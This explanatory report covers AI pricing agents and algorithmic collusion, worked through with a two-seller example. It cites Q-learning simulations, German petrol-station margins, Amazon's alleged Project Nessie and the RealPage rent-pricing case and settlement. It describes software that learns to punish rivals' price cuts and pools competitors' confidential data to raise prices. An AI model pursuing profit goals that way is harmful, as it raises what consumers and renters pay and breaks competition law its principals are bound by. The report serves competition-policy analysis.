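# AI agents that set prices, place orders and run franchise networks: effects on competition and consumers, and how they can be overseen

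## The agents, the markets they act in and the terms of competition

A market agent is software that makes or carries out a firm's commercial decisions, such as what to charge, how much to order or which contract to accept, with little or no human approval of each one. The person or firm it acts for is its principal. Hotels and airlines have used pricing programs for decades, and online marketplaces spread them to small sellers. Chen, Mislove and Wilson found that by 2015 more than a third of the vendors in a sample of over 1,600 best-selling Amazon items had automated their pricing (cited in Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*). Newer agents run on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and can also write to suppliers, negotiate and work towards a loosely worded goal. One such goal, quoted in Hadfield and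 Koh's *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), is to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months, starting with $100,000.

Rivals react to a firm's prices, suppliers plan around its orders and customers rely on its promises. Competition law and contract law have long had rules for these relationships, and the rules mostly assume that a manager makes the firm's decisions.

### How much a firm hands over

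A recommendation tool proposes a decision that a person must accept before it takes effect, while a market agent can act without that acceptance. The distinction does not depend on how sophisticated the software is. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and treats it as a choice developers make separately from the agent's capability. A one-line rule that keeps a petrol station's price a cent below that of the station across the road is therefore a market agent if it changes the price by itself, while a far more capable model that only suggests prices to the manager is a recommendation tool.

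Four degrees of delegation cover most commercial uses:

1. **The software informs.** It collects rivals' prices or forecasts demand, and a person works out what to do.
2. **The software recommends.** It proposes a price or an order, and nothing changes until a person accepts. McDonald's pricing engine, which suggests menu prices to independent restaurant owners, belongs here.
3. **The software acts unless stopped.** Its decision takes effect by default, though a person can override it or set limits in advance.
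4. **The software acts alone.** People see the results afterwards, if they look. The shops that language models run come closest to this.

Researchers have developed finer scales. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for controlling underwater machines remotely. It adopts the five levels of Feng and colleagues, which run from a user who directs every action to a user who can only watch. The coarser scale is enough for prices and orders, because a court or an angry customer will later mainly want to know whether anyone looked at the decision before it took effect.

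The cases in later sections fall at different points on this scale, and a system's place on it can shift in use. For example, a manager may receive four hundred price recommendations every morning, with a button that accepts them all. The system is formally at the second step, but if she presses the button every day without reading the recommendations, the software is setting the prices.

As of mid-2026, companies were mostly keeping customer-facing agents on narrow tasks with strict guardrails, and it was not yet clear what flexible, highly autonomous agents would be good for outside the firm, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026). The study, written for the Australian government, draws on a selection of interviews with online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups. It covers only the newer agents built on language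 models. Simpler pricing programs had been changing prices unattended for years.

A principal who hands a decision to an agent also has to specify what they want, and nobody can do that completely. Hadfield and Koh compare the problem to an incomplete contract, which has gaps because the parties cannot foresee every situation. An instruction to raise profit does not list all the methods the principal would have refused, and one way to raise profit is to stop competing.

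### Two sellers and three prices

A small market shows why that is tempting, and why it is hard to do. Two sellers offer similar products. Each pays 2 for every unit, and in each round of trading each sells

12 − 2 × (own price) + (rival's price)

units. A seller who adds 1 to its price therefore loses two sales, one of which goes to the rival.

If the rival charges *r*, a seller charging *p* earns (*p* − 2)(12 − 2*p* + *r*). That profit is highest at *p* = 4 + *r*/4. If both sellers charge 5.33, and only then, neither can gain by changing its own price alone. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium, and 5.33 is the competitive price. At that price, each seller sells 6.67 units and earns 22.2. The competitive price is well above the cost of 2 because some buyers prefer one product to the other and will pay a little more for it.

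Suppose the sellers set one price together. Each then sells 12 − *p* units and earns (*p* − 2)(12 − *p*). Profit is highest at a price of 7, where each sells 5 units and earns 25. This is the joint-monopoly price, the one a single owner of both businesses would choose. Any price above 5.33 is supracompetitive. Raising the price from 5.33 to 7 harms buyers more than it benefits sellers. Buyers pay 31% more per unit and buy a quarter less, while the sellers' profit rises by only 12.5%.

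The trouble for the sellers is that 7 invites cheating. Against a rival who charges 7, the best reply is 5.75.

| Prices in the round | Seller A earns | Seller B earns |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 5.33 | 22.2 | 22.2 |
| Both charge 7 | 25 | 25 |
| A charges 5.75, B charges 7 | 28.1 | 18.8 |

If the sellers met only once, each would undercut the other and the price of 7 would collapse, but they meet repeatedly. Suppose each charges 7 as long as the other does, and returns permanently to 5.33 if either undercuts. Undercutting then earns a seller an extra 3.1 in the first round and costs it 2.8 in every later round. Let *d* be the value today of 1 earned next round. The later losses are worth 2.8 × *d*/(1 − *d*) today, which outweighs the gain once *d* reaches about 0.53. So a seller who values next round's profit at 53% or more of today's does better to stay at 7. The threshold varies by market,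 and was about 40% in the main market that Calvano and colleagues simulated, which had a different pattern of demand.

Both figures are easy to meet. A shop that changes its prices once a month and discounts the future at 10% a year has a *d* above 0.99. If patience alone were enough to sustain the monopoly price, nearly every pair of neighbouring shops would charge it.

The arithmetic assumes that the sellers have already solved the problems that hold them back. The same threat can support a price of 6 or 6.50 as well as 7, so they have to settle on one without discussing it. Each also has to notice when the other cheats and tell cheating apart from a slow week. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) surveys the literature and reports that more sellers make all of this harder, both in theory and in laboratory experiments with people. Software affects these problems. A program that checks a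 rival's price every few minutes detects an undercut almost at once, and if it responds just as fast, the cheater gets the 28.1 for minutes instead of a month.

### Measuring the distance from competition

Studies of pricing software need a yardstick that works across markets with different costs and demand. The usual one is the profit-gain index of Calvano and colleagues:

(actual profit − competitive profit) / (joint-monopoly profit − competitive profit)

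The index is 0 when sellers earn what they would under competition and 1 when they earn what a joint monopoly would. In the two-seller market the formula is (actual profit − 22.2) / 2.8. If both sellers charge 6, each earns 24 and the index is 0.64.

This number measures sellers' gains, which can differ considerably from buyers' losses. At a price of 6, the sellers have gone only 40% of the way from 5.33 to 7, yet they already have 64% of the extra profit, because profit changes little near its peak. If both overshoot and charge 8, they again earn 24 each, so the index is still 0.64 although buyers pay a third more than they would at 6.

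A high index does not prove collusion either. Calvano and colleagues point out that, to economists, collusion requires a scheme of reward and punishment that gives each seller a reason to keep its price up. They contrast this with an earlier simulation by Waltman and Kaymak, in which learning programs held back output, and so raised prices, even when they had no memory of what rivals had done and therefore could not punish them. The programs without memory held back even more output than those with it, which looks like a failure to learn the best strategy. A firm will probably replace a program that overprices by mistake, because the mistake loses the firm money, but it has good reason to keep one that has learned to punish undercutting.

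### Agreement and parallel conduct

Sellers can arrive at a price of 7 in several ways. If the two owners agree on it over the phone, that is explicit collusion, an agreement among competitors to fix prices or divide a market. If the sellers never speak, and each keeps its price at 7 because it expects the other to retaliate against a cut, that is tacit collusion. In a hub-and-spoke arrangement, they coordinate through someone they both deal with, such as a supplier, an adviser or a software provider. Two sellers may be in such an arrangement if each gives confidential sales figures to the same pricing firm and gets back a recommendation of 7.

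Buyers pay 7 in every case, but the law treats the cases differently. In *Brooke Group Ltd. v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (1993), the US Supreme Court described tacit collusion as a process "not in itself unlawful" and noted that the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, covers agreements and monopoly. A plaintiff who can show only that prices moved together will lose. The plaintiff must also show conduct that points to an agreement, as the law firm Winston & Strawn explains in *Antitrust 101 Tacit Collusion*.

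EU law reaches somewhat further. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements and also "concerted practices", in which firms stop short of an agreement but knowingly cooperate instead of running the risks of competition. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors still leave firms free to adapt "intelligently" to what rivals do or are likely to do. But firms may not make contact, directly or through others, to influence a rival's conduct or reveal their own plans. A petrol station may display its current price by the road, even though the station opposite can see it, because drivers can see it too. A public announcement of what a firm intends to charge later is more suspect, because it does not commit the firm to its customers and can be used to signal to rivals where prices should go.

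One reason to tolerate tacit collusion, even if it costs buyers as much as an explicit agreement, is that it rarely works. The Court in *Brooke Group* called it an "anticompetitive minuet" that is "most difficult to compose and to perform", since firms that cannot talk must rely on signals that others misread. The Court was explaining why a cigarette maker was unlikely to recover its losses from a price war in this way, so the remark is weak support for a claim about markets in general. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) argues that if the law tolerates tacit collusion because people are bad at it, that reason no longer holds for programs that are good at it, and new rules are needed. Sceptics discussed in the paper reply that the experiments in which programs colluded were stylised and may overstate the danger in markets with many firms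 or fast-changing conditions.

The other answer is that a court that banned tacit collusion would have to tell sellers what to do instead, and it cannot sensibly order a petrol station owner to ignore the price posted across the road. Matching prices are also a product of hard competition. This answer would hold even if tacit collusion worked every time, and it seems the stronger defence of the present rule where people set the prices. It is weaker where software sets them, because a court could order a firm to stop giving its program a particular input.

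Once there is an agreement, a US court judges it in one of two ways, as the Supreme Court explained in *Ohio v. American Express Co.* (2018). A small group of agreements, typically between competitors, are illegal per se because they always or almost always restrict competition and reduce output, so the court need not examine their effects in the particular market. Other restraints fall under the rule of reason, which requires the court to assess market power, market structure and the restraint's actual effect on competition.

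### What a franchise is

All of this depends on the sellers being competitors, which is not obvious in a franchise. A franchisor owns a brand and a way of doing business. A franchisee is an independent owner who runs an outlet under that brand, usually with their own money and staff, and keeps what is left after costs and fees. The main fee is typically a percentage of the outlet's sales. The franchisor also sets standards for things like products, equipment and premises, so that outlets are much the same everywhere. Two outlets of one brand in the same street may have different owners and compete for the same customers.

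How competition law treats a chain's pricing depends partly on who owns the outlets. The Commission's guidelines treat companies under the decisive influence of one parent as a single undertaking, whose parts do not compete with each other for legal purposes. A chain that owns all its shops can therefore set their prices as it likes. Separately owned outlets do not get that treatment automatically, and the guidelines' rules on exchanging information apply to competitors within a brand as well as between brands. A franchisor's limit on what its franchisees may charge is a vertical restraint, meaning one between firms at different levels of the supply chain, and US courts generally judge it under the rule of reason. But a franchisor that passes price information from one owner to another could also be acting as a hub.

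The franchisor and the owner can prefer different prices because of the fee. The franchisor is paid out of sales, so it wants high revenue, while the owner bears the cost of 2 per unit. If one outlet of the brand competes in the two-seller market with an outside rival that charges 5.33, the owner earns most by also charging 5.33. The franchisor would prefer 4.33, which maximizes the outlet's revenue but cuts the owner's profit before fees from 22.2 to 20.2. If both sellers are outlets of the brand, the franchisor would want both to charge 6, which maximizes their combined revenue. That price is above the competitive price and earns each owner 24 before fees.

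## German petrol stations: pricing software that learns from rivals

In 2020 Calvano and colleagues put two pricing programs into a simulated market, gave them no information about demand, costs or each other, and let them try out prices until their behaviour settled. The resulting prices were well above the competitive level. A year later four economists reported that margins at German petrol stations had risen where neighbouring stations both appeared to have installed pricing software. Much of the worry that market agents can weaken competition without any agreement rests on these two studies, although they are less closely connected than they appear.

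### How Q-learning sets a price

The simulated sellers used Q-learning, a trial-and-error learning method from 1989. A Q-learning program keeps a table with a row for each situation it can be in, called a state, and a column for each price it can charge. In the main experiment, the state was the two sellers' prices in the previous round. Each seller could choose among 15 prices, from a little below the competitive price to a little above the monopoly price, so the table had 225 rows and 3,375 cells. Each cell holds the program's current estimate of the total profit it will earn from now on if it charges that price in that state and chooses as well as it can afterwards. Profit in later rounds is discounted by the factor *d* from the two-seller market.

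Every round has the same steps:

1. The program finds the row for last round's prices.
2. It either picks the price with the highest number in that row or experiments with a price at random. At first it always experiments, and it does so less and less as time passes.
3. Both sellers' prices take effect, and the program records its profit.
4. It corrects the one cell it has just used:

new value = (1 − *α*) × old value + *α* × (profit + *d* × highest value in the next row)

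The learning rate *α* is the weight the program gives to its latest experience.

Suppose two such programs are in the two-seller market, with *d* at 0.95 and *α* at 0.15, and both have been charging 7. Staying at that price earns each 25 a round, which is worth 500 over time. One program's cell for undercutting at 5.75 holds 502, so it undercuts and earns 28.1 that round. But the best value in its next row is only 470, because the rival has tended to answer a cut with a cut in earlier rounds. The program therefore updates the cell to 0.85 × 502 + 0.15 × (28.1 + 0.95 × 470), or 497.9. That is less than 500, so the next time both prices are at 7 the program will keep its own there, even though it has no model of the rival and no concept of retaliation.

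### What the programs learned

Calvano and colleagues tested 10,000 combinations of learning rate and experimentation. The average profit-gain index was between 0.70 and 0.90, much nearer to joint monopoly than to competition. In the setting they studied most closely, the index was 0.85 with two sellers, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. Early laboratory experiments with people rarely found tacit collusion among three sellers and almost never among four, although some later ones did.

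They then tested whether the programs punished price cuts. After the programs had settled, they forced one program to cut its price for one round, to the level that would earn it the most in that round, and then let both run as before. The other program cut its price in the next round. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. The forced cut lost money in more than 95% of cases, and the program that made it lost 3–4% of its discounted profit on average. The punishment was fairly mild. From a starting price of 1.78, one of the most common, the other program dropped to about 1.54, roughly 13% lower, regardless of the size of the original cut.

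The most telling result was that, after a small price cut, both programs went below the cut price before raising their prices again. This pattern fits a price war, whereas prices that simply drifted back to their usual level would not have fallen further. The programs also priced much more competitively when punishment could not work. The index fell to 0.16 when they valued next round's profit at only 35% of this round's, and it was similarly low when they had no memory of past prices.

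### How far the simulation carries

With middling settings, the programs needed 850,000 rounds on average to settle, or about eight years for a shop that changes its price every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start rising long before that, and that a firm would train its program offline before using it. They tested the second point by pairing trained programs with new rivals. The index dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20, so most of what a program had learned applied only to its old rival. It then recovered in less than a tenth of the original time, though not quite to the old level. Offline training is therefore only a partial answer, because a tenth of eight years is still most of a year, and costs and demand in a real market would change in that time.

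The sellers in the main experiments also ran the same kind of program, and Calvano and colleagues accept that this may make coordination easier. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) describes a result by Hansen and co-authors in which two identical programs with no randomness can arrive at high prices because they always try the same price at the same moment, so neither gets data on what it would earn by undercutting the other. Calvano's programs experimented independently, so this cannot fully explain their prices, but it could matter where neighbouring shops buy the same software.

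Other researchers have produced high prices with programs that had not explored enough to find more profitable prices. Calvano and colleagues checked for this by calculating the best possible reply to each program's final strategy. In about half the sessions, both programs were already playing their best replies, and the average loss from not doing so was 0.2% of profit. The programs therefore made few mistakes at the prices they actually charged, but they were less reliable in situations that seldom arose.

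Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2024), in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, also distinguish collusion from other causes of high prices. The distinction affects the remedy, because better software would correct high prices caused by a mistake but might make collusion worse. Most of this research looks at price alone, as *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) points out, whereas real sellers on online marketplaces must also decide how much to spend on advertising.

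### Finding the software in the prices

Germany was a good place to look for the effect outside computer simulations. Since August 2013, its petrol stations have had to report every price change to a public authority within a minute. Apps and satnavs then show the prices to drivers. The government wanted to increase competition, but the data also give pricing programs a live feed of every rival's price.

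*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) uses these records for about 16,000 stations from January 2016 to December 2018. According to the trade press, pricing software based on machine learning became widely available in Germany in 2017. Nobody had published a list of the stations that bought it, so the researchers had to infer adoption from the prices.

The researchers tracked how many times a day each station changed its price, how large the changes were, and how fast it reacted to a rival. For each measure, they found the week when the station's behaviour shifted most sharply. They counted a station as an adopter of pricing software if at least two of these shifts fell within four weeks of each other. About 30% of stations qualified, most of them in mid-2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) summarises the version of the study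 accepted for publication, which replaced the size of price changes with reactions to crude-oil prices and to local weather. By that test only about 20% had adopted, so the list of adopters depends a good deal on the choice of measures.

A simple comparison of adopters with other stations would still mislead. A capable manager might both buy the software and run a more profitable station, so the manager's effect on profit would be mistaken for the software's. Economists deal with this by using an instrument, something that makes adoption more likely but has no other connection with the outcome. Assad and colleagues used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software. A headquarters that backs the software may encourage a station to install it by paying part of the cost or training the staff, and it is unlikely to have backed the software because of one station's manager.

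With this method they estimated that adoption raised margins by 0.8 cents a litre on average, or about 9%. The average hides large differences between local markets:

| Local market (one postcode area) | Change in margin |
|---|---|
| Adopting station with no rival | No significant change |
| Adopting station with rivals | Up 0.9 cents a litre |
| Two stations, one adopts | No change |
| Two stations, both adopt | Up 3.2 cents a litre, about 38% |

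Where both stations adopted the software, the average price rose by 4 cents a litre, which adds €2 to a 50-litre tank. The estimates have changed between versions, but all show an increase. Clark and Ershov give about 15% for all adopters and almost 40% for markets of two or three stations that all adopted, while MSI (2024), announcing a talk by Ershov, put the second figure at 30%.

Comparing markets gives better evidence than any single figure. Margins hardly moved at stations without rivals, and their highest prices fell, although software that only forecast demand better should have helped these stations too. Margins also did not move in two-station markets where only one station had the software.

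Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which also suggests that it was learning. Around then, each station became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but no more likely to follow a price increase. The more expensive station also undercut the cheaper one less often. Calvano's programs behaved in roughly the same way.

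### What the German prices leave open

The researchers inferred which stations had adopted pricing software, so a station that reorganised its pricing by hand in the summer of 2017 could look like an adopter. A German trade magazine reported that software from the Danish company a2i Systems had been available in the country since that summer, but a2i told the researchers that it had never been active there. Nobody outside the industry knows which stations used which program. If two neighbours bought the same one, its supplier might have coordinated their prices in a hub-and-spoke arrangement, which is a different problem from two separate programs adapting to each other. For this reason, Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to conduct a census of the software.

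The instrument fails if the brands that promoted the software changed something else that affected margins at the same time, such as how closely headquarters controlled prices. The researchers ruled out one rival explanation, Shell's guarantee from 2015 to match nearby prices for loyalty-card holders. Leaving out Shell stations and their direct competitors did not change the main findings. The researchers had no sales figures for individual stations, so they measured the margin on each litre rather than total profit.

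It is also unclear whether the programs *learned* to charge more. A year's delay fits slow learning, but it would also fit a supplier adjusting its product over the first year. The most detailed public description of such a program is a2i's account of its own, which mentions no deliberate experimentation. Assad and colleagues think it sounds closer to passive learning, in which a program adapts to what rivals have done so far. Milgrom and Roberts showed in earlier theoretical work that a passive learner that always picks the best price for the moment cannot reach collusion. A program that plans a sequence of prices might, and speed alone could help it do so.

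The study is therefore good evidence that pricing software raised margins where all competitors used it, but much weaker evidence that the software learned on its own to collude, as the simulated programs did.

Evidence from online shops also suggests that the speed of price changes matters. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, tracked prices at the five largest online retailers of allergy medicines. Two could change prices within an hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them only once a week, early on Sunday mornings. The fast retailers reacted quickly when the slow ones changed prices. In Brown and MacKay's model, simple rules that respond to rivals' prices can raise prices even when every firm is competing. A retailer that can change prices only on Sundays has little reason to offer a discount if its rival will respond within the hour and the discount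 has to last all week.

### High prices without threats

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that forbidding programs that punish rivals for cutting prices would not be enough to stop algorithms from driving up prices. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* brought wider attention to the proof in October 2025.

Their argument is based on regret, which is how much more a seller would have earned by following a different pricing rule on the same market history. A no-regret program is one whose average regret, measured against the best single price it could have charged throughout, shrinks towards zero. A no-swap-regret program meets a stricter test, which is that it could not have earned more by replacing one of its prices with another throughout, for instance by charging 5 every time it charged 6. Hartline, Long and Zhang showed in 2024 that two sellers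 who both use no-swap-regret programs end up at competitive prices on average. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues asked what happens when only one seller uses such a program.

Suppose buyers will pay up to 1, the product costs nothing to make, and the cheaper seller gets every sale. Competition should push the price down almost to zero. Now suppose one seller ignores its rival and picks its price at random each round. In 37% of rounds it charges 1, and in the rest it charges between 0.37 and 1. Across all rounds, the chance that its price is above any level *p* in that range is 0.37/*p*.

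The other seller uses a learning program. If the program charges *p*, it makes the sale with probability 0.37/*p*, so it earns 0.37 a round on average whichever *p* it picks. A slight change to the lottery makes a price just under 1 the program's best choice. Once it settles there, it wins the 37% of rounds in which the lottery draws a price of 1. The lottery seller wins the rest at lower prices, also earning about 0.37 a round. Buyers pay 0.74 on average, nearly three-quarters of the monopoly price.

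Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found the same fraction numerically, but could formally prove only smaller ones. They also show that the lottery need not be finely tuned, because prices end up high whenever the second seller earns at least as much as it would by choosing prices at random. In some versions, neither seller could do better by switching to another algorithm, so the arrangement can last.

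Neither seller makes a threat in the usual sense. The lottery cannot respond to anything, and the learning program just moves towards whatever price has earned the most. Still, if the lottery seller began to undercut all the time, the program would lower its price too, and that possibility has some of the deterrent effect of a threat. The model also favours high prices, because total demand is fixed and no buyer ever decides to go without.

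Hartline does not regard this as collusion. He told Quanta that collusion is "a two-way thing" and that a seller must always be able to stay out of it. He would ban every pricing algorithm except the no-swap-regret kind, which a regulator could check by auditing a seller's regret. Aaron Roth, a co-author of the paper, points out that the lottery seller's fault is having regret, and that a firm can have regret by being "kind of dumb", which has never been illegal. Roth's point is hard to answer under present law, because requiring every firm to use good pricing software would go well beyond banning agreements.

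### Amazon's Project Nessie

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleges that Amazon raised prices by predicting how its rivals would react. In September 2023, the FTC and 17 state attorneys general sued Amazon, accusing it of operating an illegal monopoly, as Shepardson reported for Reuters. The complaint, quoted by PYMNTS, describes a "secret algorithm" with the internal code name Project Nessie. The FTC says that Nessie identified products for which other online shops were likely to follow an Amazon price rise, and that Amazon then raised those prices and kept them up if the others followed. The FTC estimates that this brought in more than $1 billion in extra profit, according to Cord Cutters News.

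The alleged scheme requires no agreement and no learning by the rivals, because a shop whose software automatically matches Amazon's price will also match its price increases. The FTC is relying on its power to act against "unfair methods of competition", which can cover conduct by a single firm.

Amazon disputes this account. Its spokesman Tim Doyle said in 2023 that the company had used Nessie to stop its price matching from driving some prices unsustainably low. He said the project ran for a few years on some products, did not work as intended and ended years before the suit.

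Price matching is also in dispute. *How Amazon's AI Algorithms Raise the Prices You Pay* (Washington Monthly, 2026) describes allegations that another Amazon algorithm matched competitors' prices to the penny but never undercut them, so rivals could not win customers with a discount. The executive Jeff Wilke allegedly argued for this "game theory approach" and predicted that both Amazon's and its competitors' prices would rise. If this is accurate, people at Amazon foresaw the effect that the German researchers had to infer from price records.

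No court has yet decided whether Amazon's Nessie project was unlawful. Judge John Chun let the FTC's case proceed in autumn 2024 but dismissed some of the states' claims (Fortune, 2024), and in March 2025 New Jersey and Pennsylvania permanently lost their state-law claims over the project, according to Law360. Chun first planned the trial for October 2026 and later moved it to 29 March 2027, according to MLex's *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027* (2025). That was still the date at the end of November 2026, and the judge will hear the case without a jury, according to Rhodes (2026), in *Price Fixing*. The trial may be delayed again. A California judge has called the planned January start of another trial against Amazon unrealistic, and Amazon and the FTC now disagree over whether the March date can stand, according to Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's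 FTC, Calif. Trials*.

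## RealPage: one pricing program for many landlords

The German researchers could not tell whether neighbouring petrol stations had bought the same program, but there is much less doubt that many US landlords did. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) reports that RealPage, a software company in Richardson, Texas, bought its main competitor in December 2017 and then supplied over 95% of the apartment buildings that used pricing software. By 2023 its products were recommending rents for about 4.2 million homes, roughly a tenth of all US rentals. RealPage produced these recommendations using confidential data it collected from the landlords, who compete with each other for tenants.

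### From lease data to a recommended rent

RealPage had three products. AI Revenue Management (AIRM) and the older YieldStar took their data from the programs landlords use to track leases and rent payments. The data covered rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and acceptances, and occupancy forecasts, according to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025). A landlord can look up the rent a rival advertises, but not the rent a tenant agreed to or how many of the rival's leases expire in a given month. The third product, Lease Rent Options (LRO), came from a competitor RealPage had bought and used data that landlords typed in themselves.

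RealPage has not published the full calculation. In outline, AIRM did the following:

1. One model predicted how likely a prospective tenant was to apply for an apartment in the building. Two others predicted how likely current tenants were to renew, before and after the landlord had approved a renewal offer.
2. The software worked out how many apartments of each floor plan the landlord should have let by a given date to reach its occupancy target.
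3. It estimated how strongly demand responded to price and looked for the rent that would balance supply and demand. RealPage says that a building's own supply and demand matter much more than a competitor's rents, but that pooled rent data help to determine how sensitive renters are to price.
4. It applied special rules, called guardrails, that could override the models.

Some of these rules favoured higher rents. The government alleged that the software used competitors' data to set a price floor and a price ceiling, and that its recommendations could go above the ceiling but never below the floor. With a floor of $1,700 and a ceiling of $2,000, the software would raise a calculated rent of $1,650 to $1,700 in a weak month, but could recommend $2,050 in a strong one. Another rule raised the recommended rent once a floor plan had reached its target occupancy.

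AIRM was formally a recommendation tool that landlords could overrule, but doing so took effort. According to *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (White House Council of Economic Advisers, 2024), the government's complaint alleged that RealPage pushed landlords to switch on automatic acceptance. Managers who wanted to reject a recommendation had to give a business reason for each floor plan, and RealPage's pricing advisers followed up on refusals. Managers reportedly accepted 80–90% of the recommendations. Where a landlord had switched on automatic acceptance, the software was a market agent that set prices unless someone stopped it.

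### One adviser for both sellers

Calvano's simulated sellers had to learn how their rivals would react, and the German stations could see only posted prices. A common adviser can recommend a high price to all its clients, so it does not need to learn how they react to each other or to detect and punish price cuts.

In the two-seller market, a seller that raises its price by 1 loses two sales if its rival's price stays the same, but only one if its rival makes the same increase, because customers who would have switched find the other product more expensive too. A program that advises both sellers will recommend the competitive price of 5.33 if it assumes a loss of two sales, and the joint-monopoly price of 7 if it assumes a loss of one. Calder-Wang and Kim say that outsiders do not know which kind of figure RealPage's software used.

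A program can also unintentionally underestimate how many sales a seller would lose by raising its price. If it learns from months in which both sellers raised their prices together and each lost one sale, it will estimate that a seller raising its price alone would also lose only one. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) examines this error in theory and in simulations based on Boston apartments. The error can occur whether sellers use separate programs or the same one, so high rents alone would not show that RealPage had designed its software to produce them.

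It is also unclear whether a software company would want to recommend high prices. Calder-Wang and Kim cite the economist Joseph Harrington's argument that it should recommend competitive prices, because landlords would otherwise be reluctant to sign up. They reply that a company with many landlords as customers could raise all their profits by coordinating them, which would give the landlords a reason to stay.

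### What it cost renters

In December 2024 the Council of Economic Advisers estimated that coordination through RealPage's software had cost renters $3.8 billion in 2023. That was $70 a month, or 4% of the rent, for the average apartment priced with the software.

The method in the Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024) starts with two elasticities from an earlier draft of Calder-Wang and Kim's study. An elasticity here is the percentage of demand lost when rent rises by 1%. It is 4.79 for a building that raises its rent alone and 1.93 if all buildings raise theirs. For landlords who share a program, the method uses an elasticity between these two figures, chosen according to the program's share of local apartments. A standard formula then gives the most profitable margin, as a share of the price, as 1 divided by that elasticity.

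If a program covers a quarter of the local apartments and their average rent is $1,800, the elasticity for its users as a group is 4.79 − 0.25 × (4.79 − 1.93), or 4.075. The margin is 1 / 4.075, or 24.5% of the rent, which implies a cost of $1,358. A landlord with that cost who acted alone would charge 1,358 / (1 − 1/4.79), or $1,717. Coordination therefore adds an estimated $83 to the monthly rent.

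This method assumes that the landlords coordinate and estimates the cost. It would give the same $83 for a program with the same market share that advised each landlord independently. The result also depends heavily on the elasticities. Calder-Wang and Kim have since revised theirs to 3.26 and 1.30, which would raise the $83 to $141. RealPage's spokeswoman called the report "riddled with flawed assumptions", according to Axios' *Landlords' expensive software drives up cost for Richmond renters* (2025). But the estimate leaves out landlords who did not use the software but could raise their own rents once its users did.

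To test for coordination, Calder-Wang and Kim combined data on rents and occupancy for about 37,000 buildings in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019 with their own record of which management companies had adopted which software, and when.

Their first result supports the defence that the software mainly helps landlords respond to demand. In 2009, during the recession, buildings with pricing software charged about 3.8% less than comparable buildings without it. In 2015, during the recovery, they charged about 2.7% more and had more empty apartments. A program that only held rents up would not have cut them faster than other landlords when demand fell. The lower rents in 2009 benefited tenants and probably filled apartments that would otherwise have stood empty.

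Where more of the surrounding apartments used the same software, its users charged higher rents and had more vacancies. For YieldStar, going from almost no use in a neighbourhood to universal use was associated with rents about 4% higher and occupancy 4 percentage points lower. Neighbours' use of the other company's software made no clear difference. The German study had found a similar pattern, with higher margins only where both stations had adopted pricing software. Better responses to demand cannot explain the combination of higher rents and more vacancies, because strong demand would have raised both rents and occupancy. Higher costs in the neighbourhoods where the software was more common could still explain it.

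Calder-Wang and Kim modelled how renters in ten cities choose between apartments. They calculated the markup each building would charge if its manager cared only about its owner's profit, and the markup if the manager cared about the profits of everyone using the same software. Subtracting a markup from the actual rent gives the building's implied cost. That cost should not depend on how many similar buildings are nearby, so the better assumption is the one whose implied costs depend less on that number. From 2009 to 2017, the joint-profit assumption fitted better than the individual-profit one for the users of each program. There was no significant evidence of coordination between users of one program and users of the other.

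The estimated effect in 2019 was $25 a month per home, or 1.4% of the average rent. Over 4.2 million homes that comes to $1.26 billion a year, although the paper gives $1.5 billion. At a conference in February 2026, Calder-Wang and Kim presented a higher figure of $53 a month, which assumes that RealPage coordinated all its customers after buying LRO. The evidence for the higher figure is weaker, because RealPage has said that the two databases remained separate, and the test could not distinguish full coordination from competition for 2018 and 2019.

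In Seattle in 2009, when few buildings used it, the software on balance lowered the rents its users charged. By 2019 it was raising them, because many more landlords used it and demand was strong. So the software can lower rents in a downturn and still cost tenants money over a longer period.

Calder-Wang and Kim had no access to the software and describe their results as "not forensic evidence of collusion". Landlords with better information might also charge different rents without coordinating. In *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) are developing a method to estimate how much of the increase could come from pooled information alone.

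### The government's case and the settlement

The Justice Department and several states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six large landlords as defendants in January 2025. They alleged that the landlords had agreed to share confidential data through RealPage and to use software that aligned their prices. RealPage and its customers had allegedly said that a rising tide lifts all ships. The plaintiffs also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for such software, arguing that a competitor could not match its recommendations without building a similar pool of confidential data.

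RealPage and the department announced a settlement on 24 November 2025. It includes no financial penalty and no finding of wrongdoing, as the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) notes. The Justice Department explains what each of the main terms is for:

| Subject | What RealPage must do | What the term is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Data behind each recommendation | Use only the owner's own confidential data and public data, with narrow exceptions | Rivals' current leases influencing a landlord's rent |
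| Data for training models | Use confidential data only if it is at least 12 months old and not from an active lease | Models that reflect rivals' present or planned terms |
| Geography | Keep existing models to states or larger areas, and new ones to the whole country | Models tuned to a local market |
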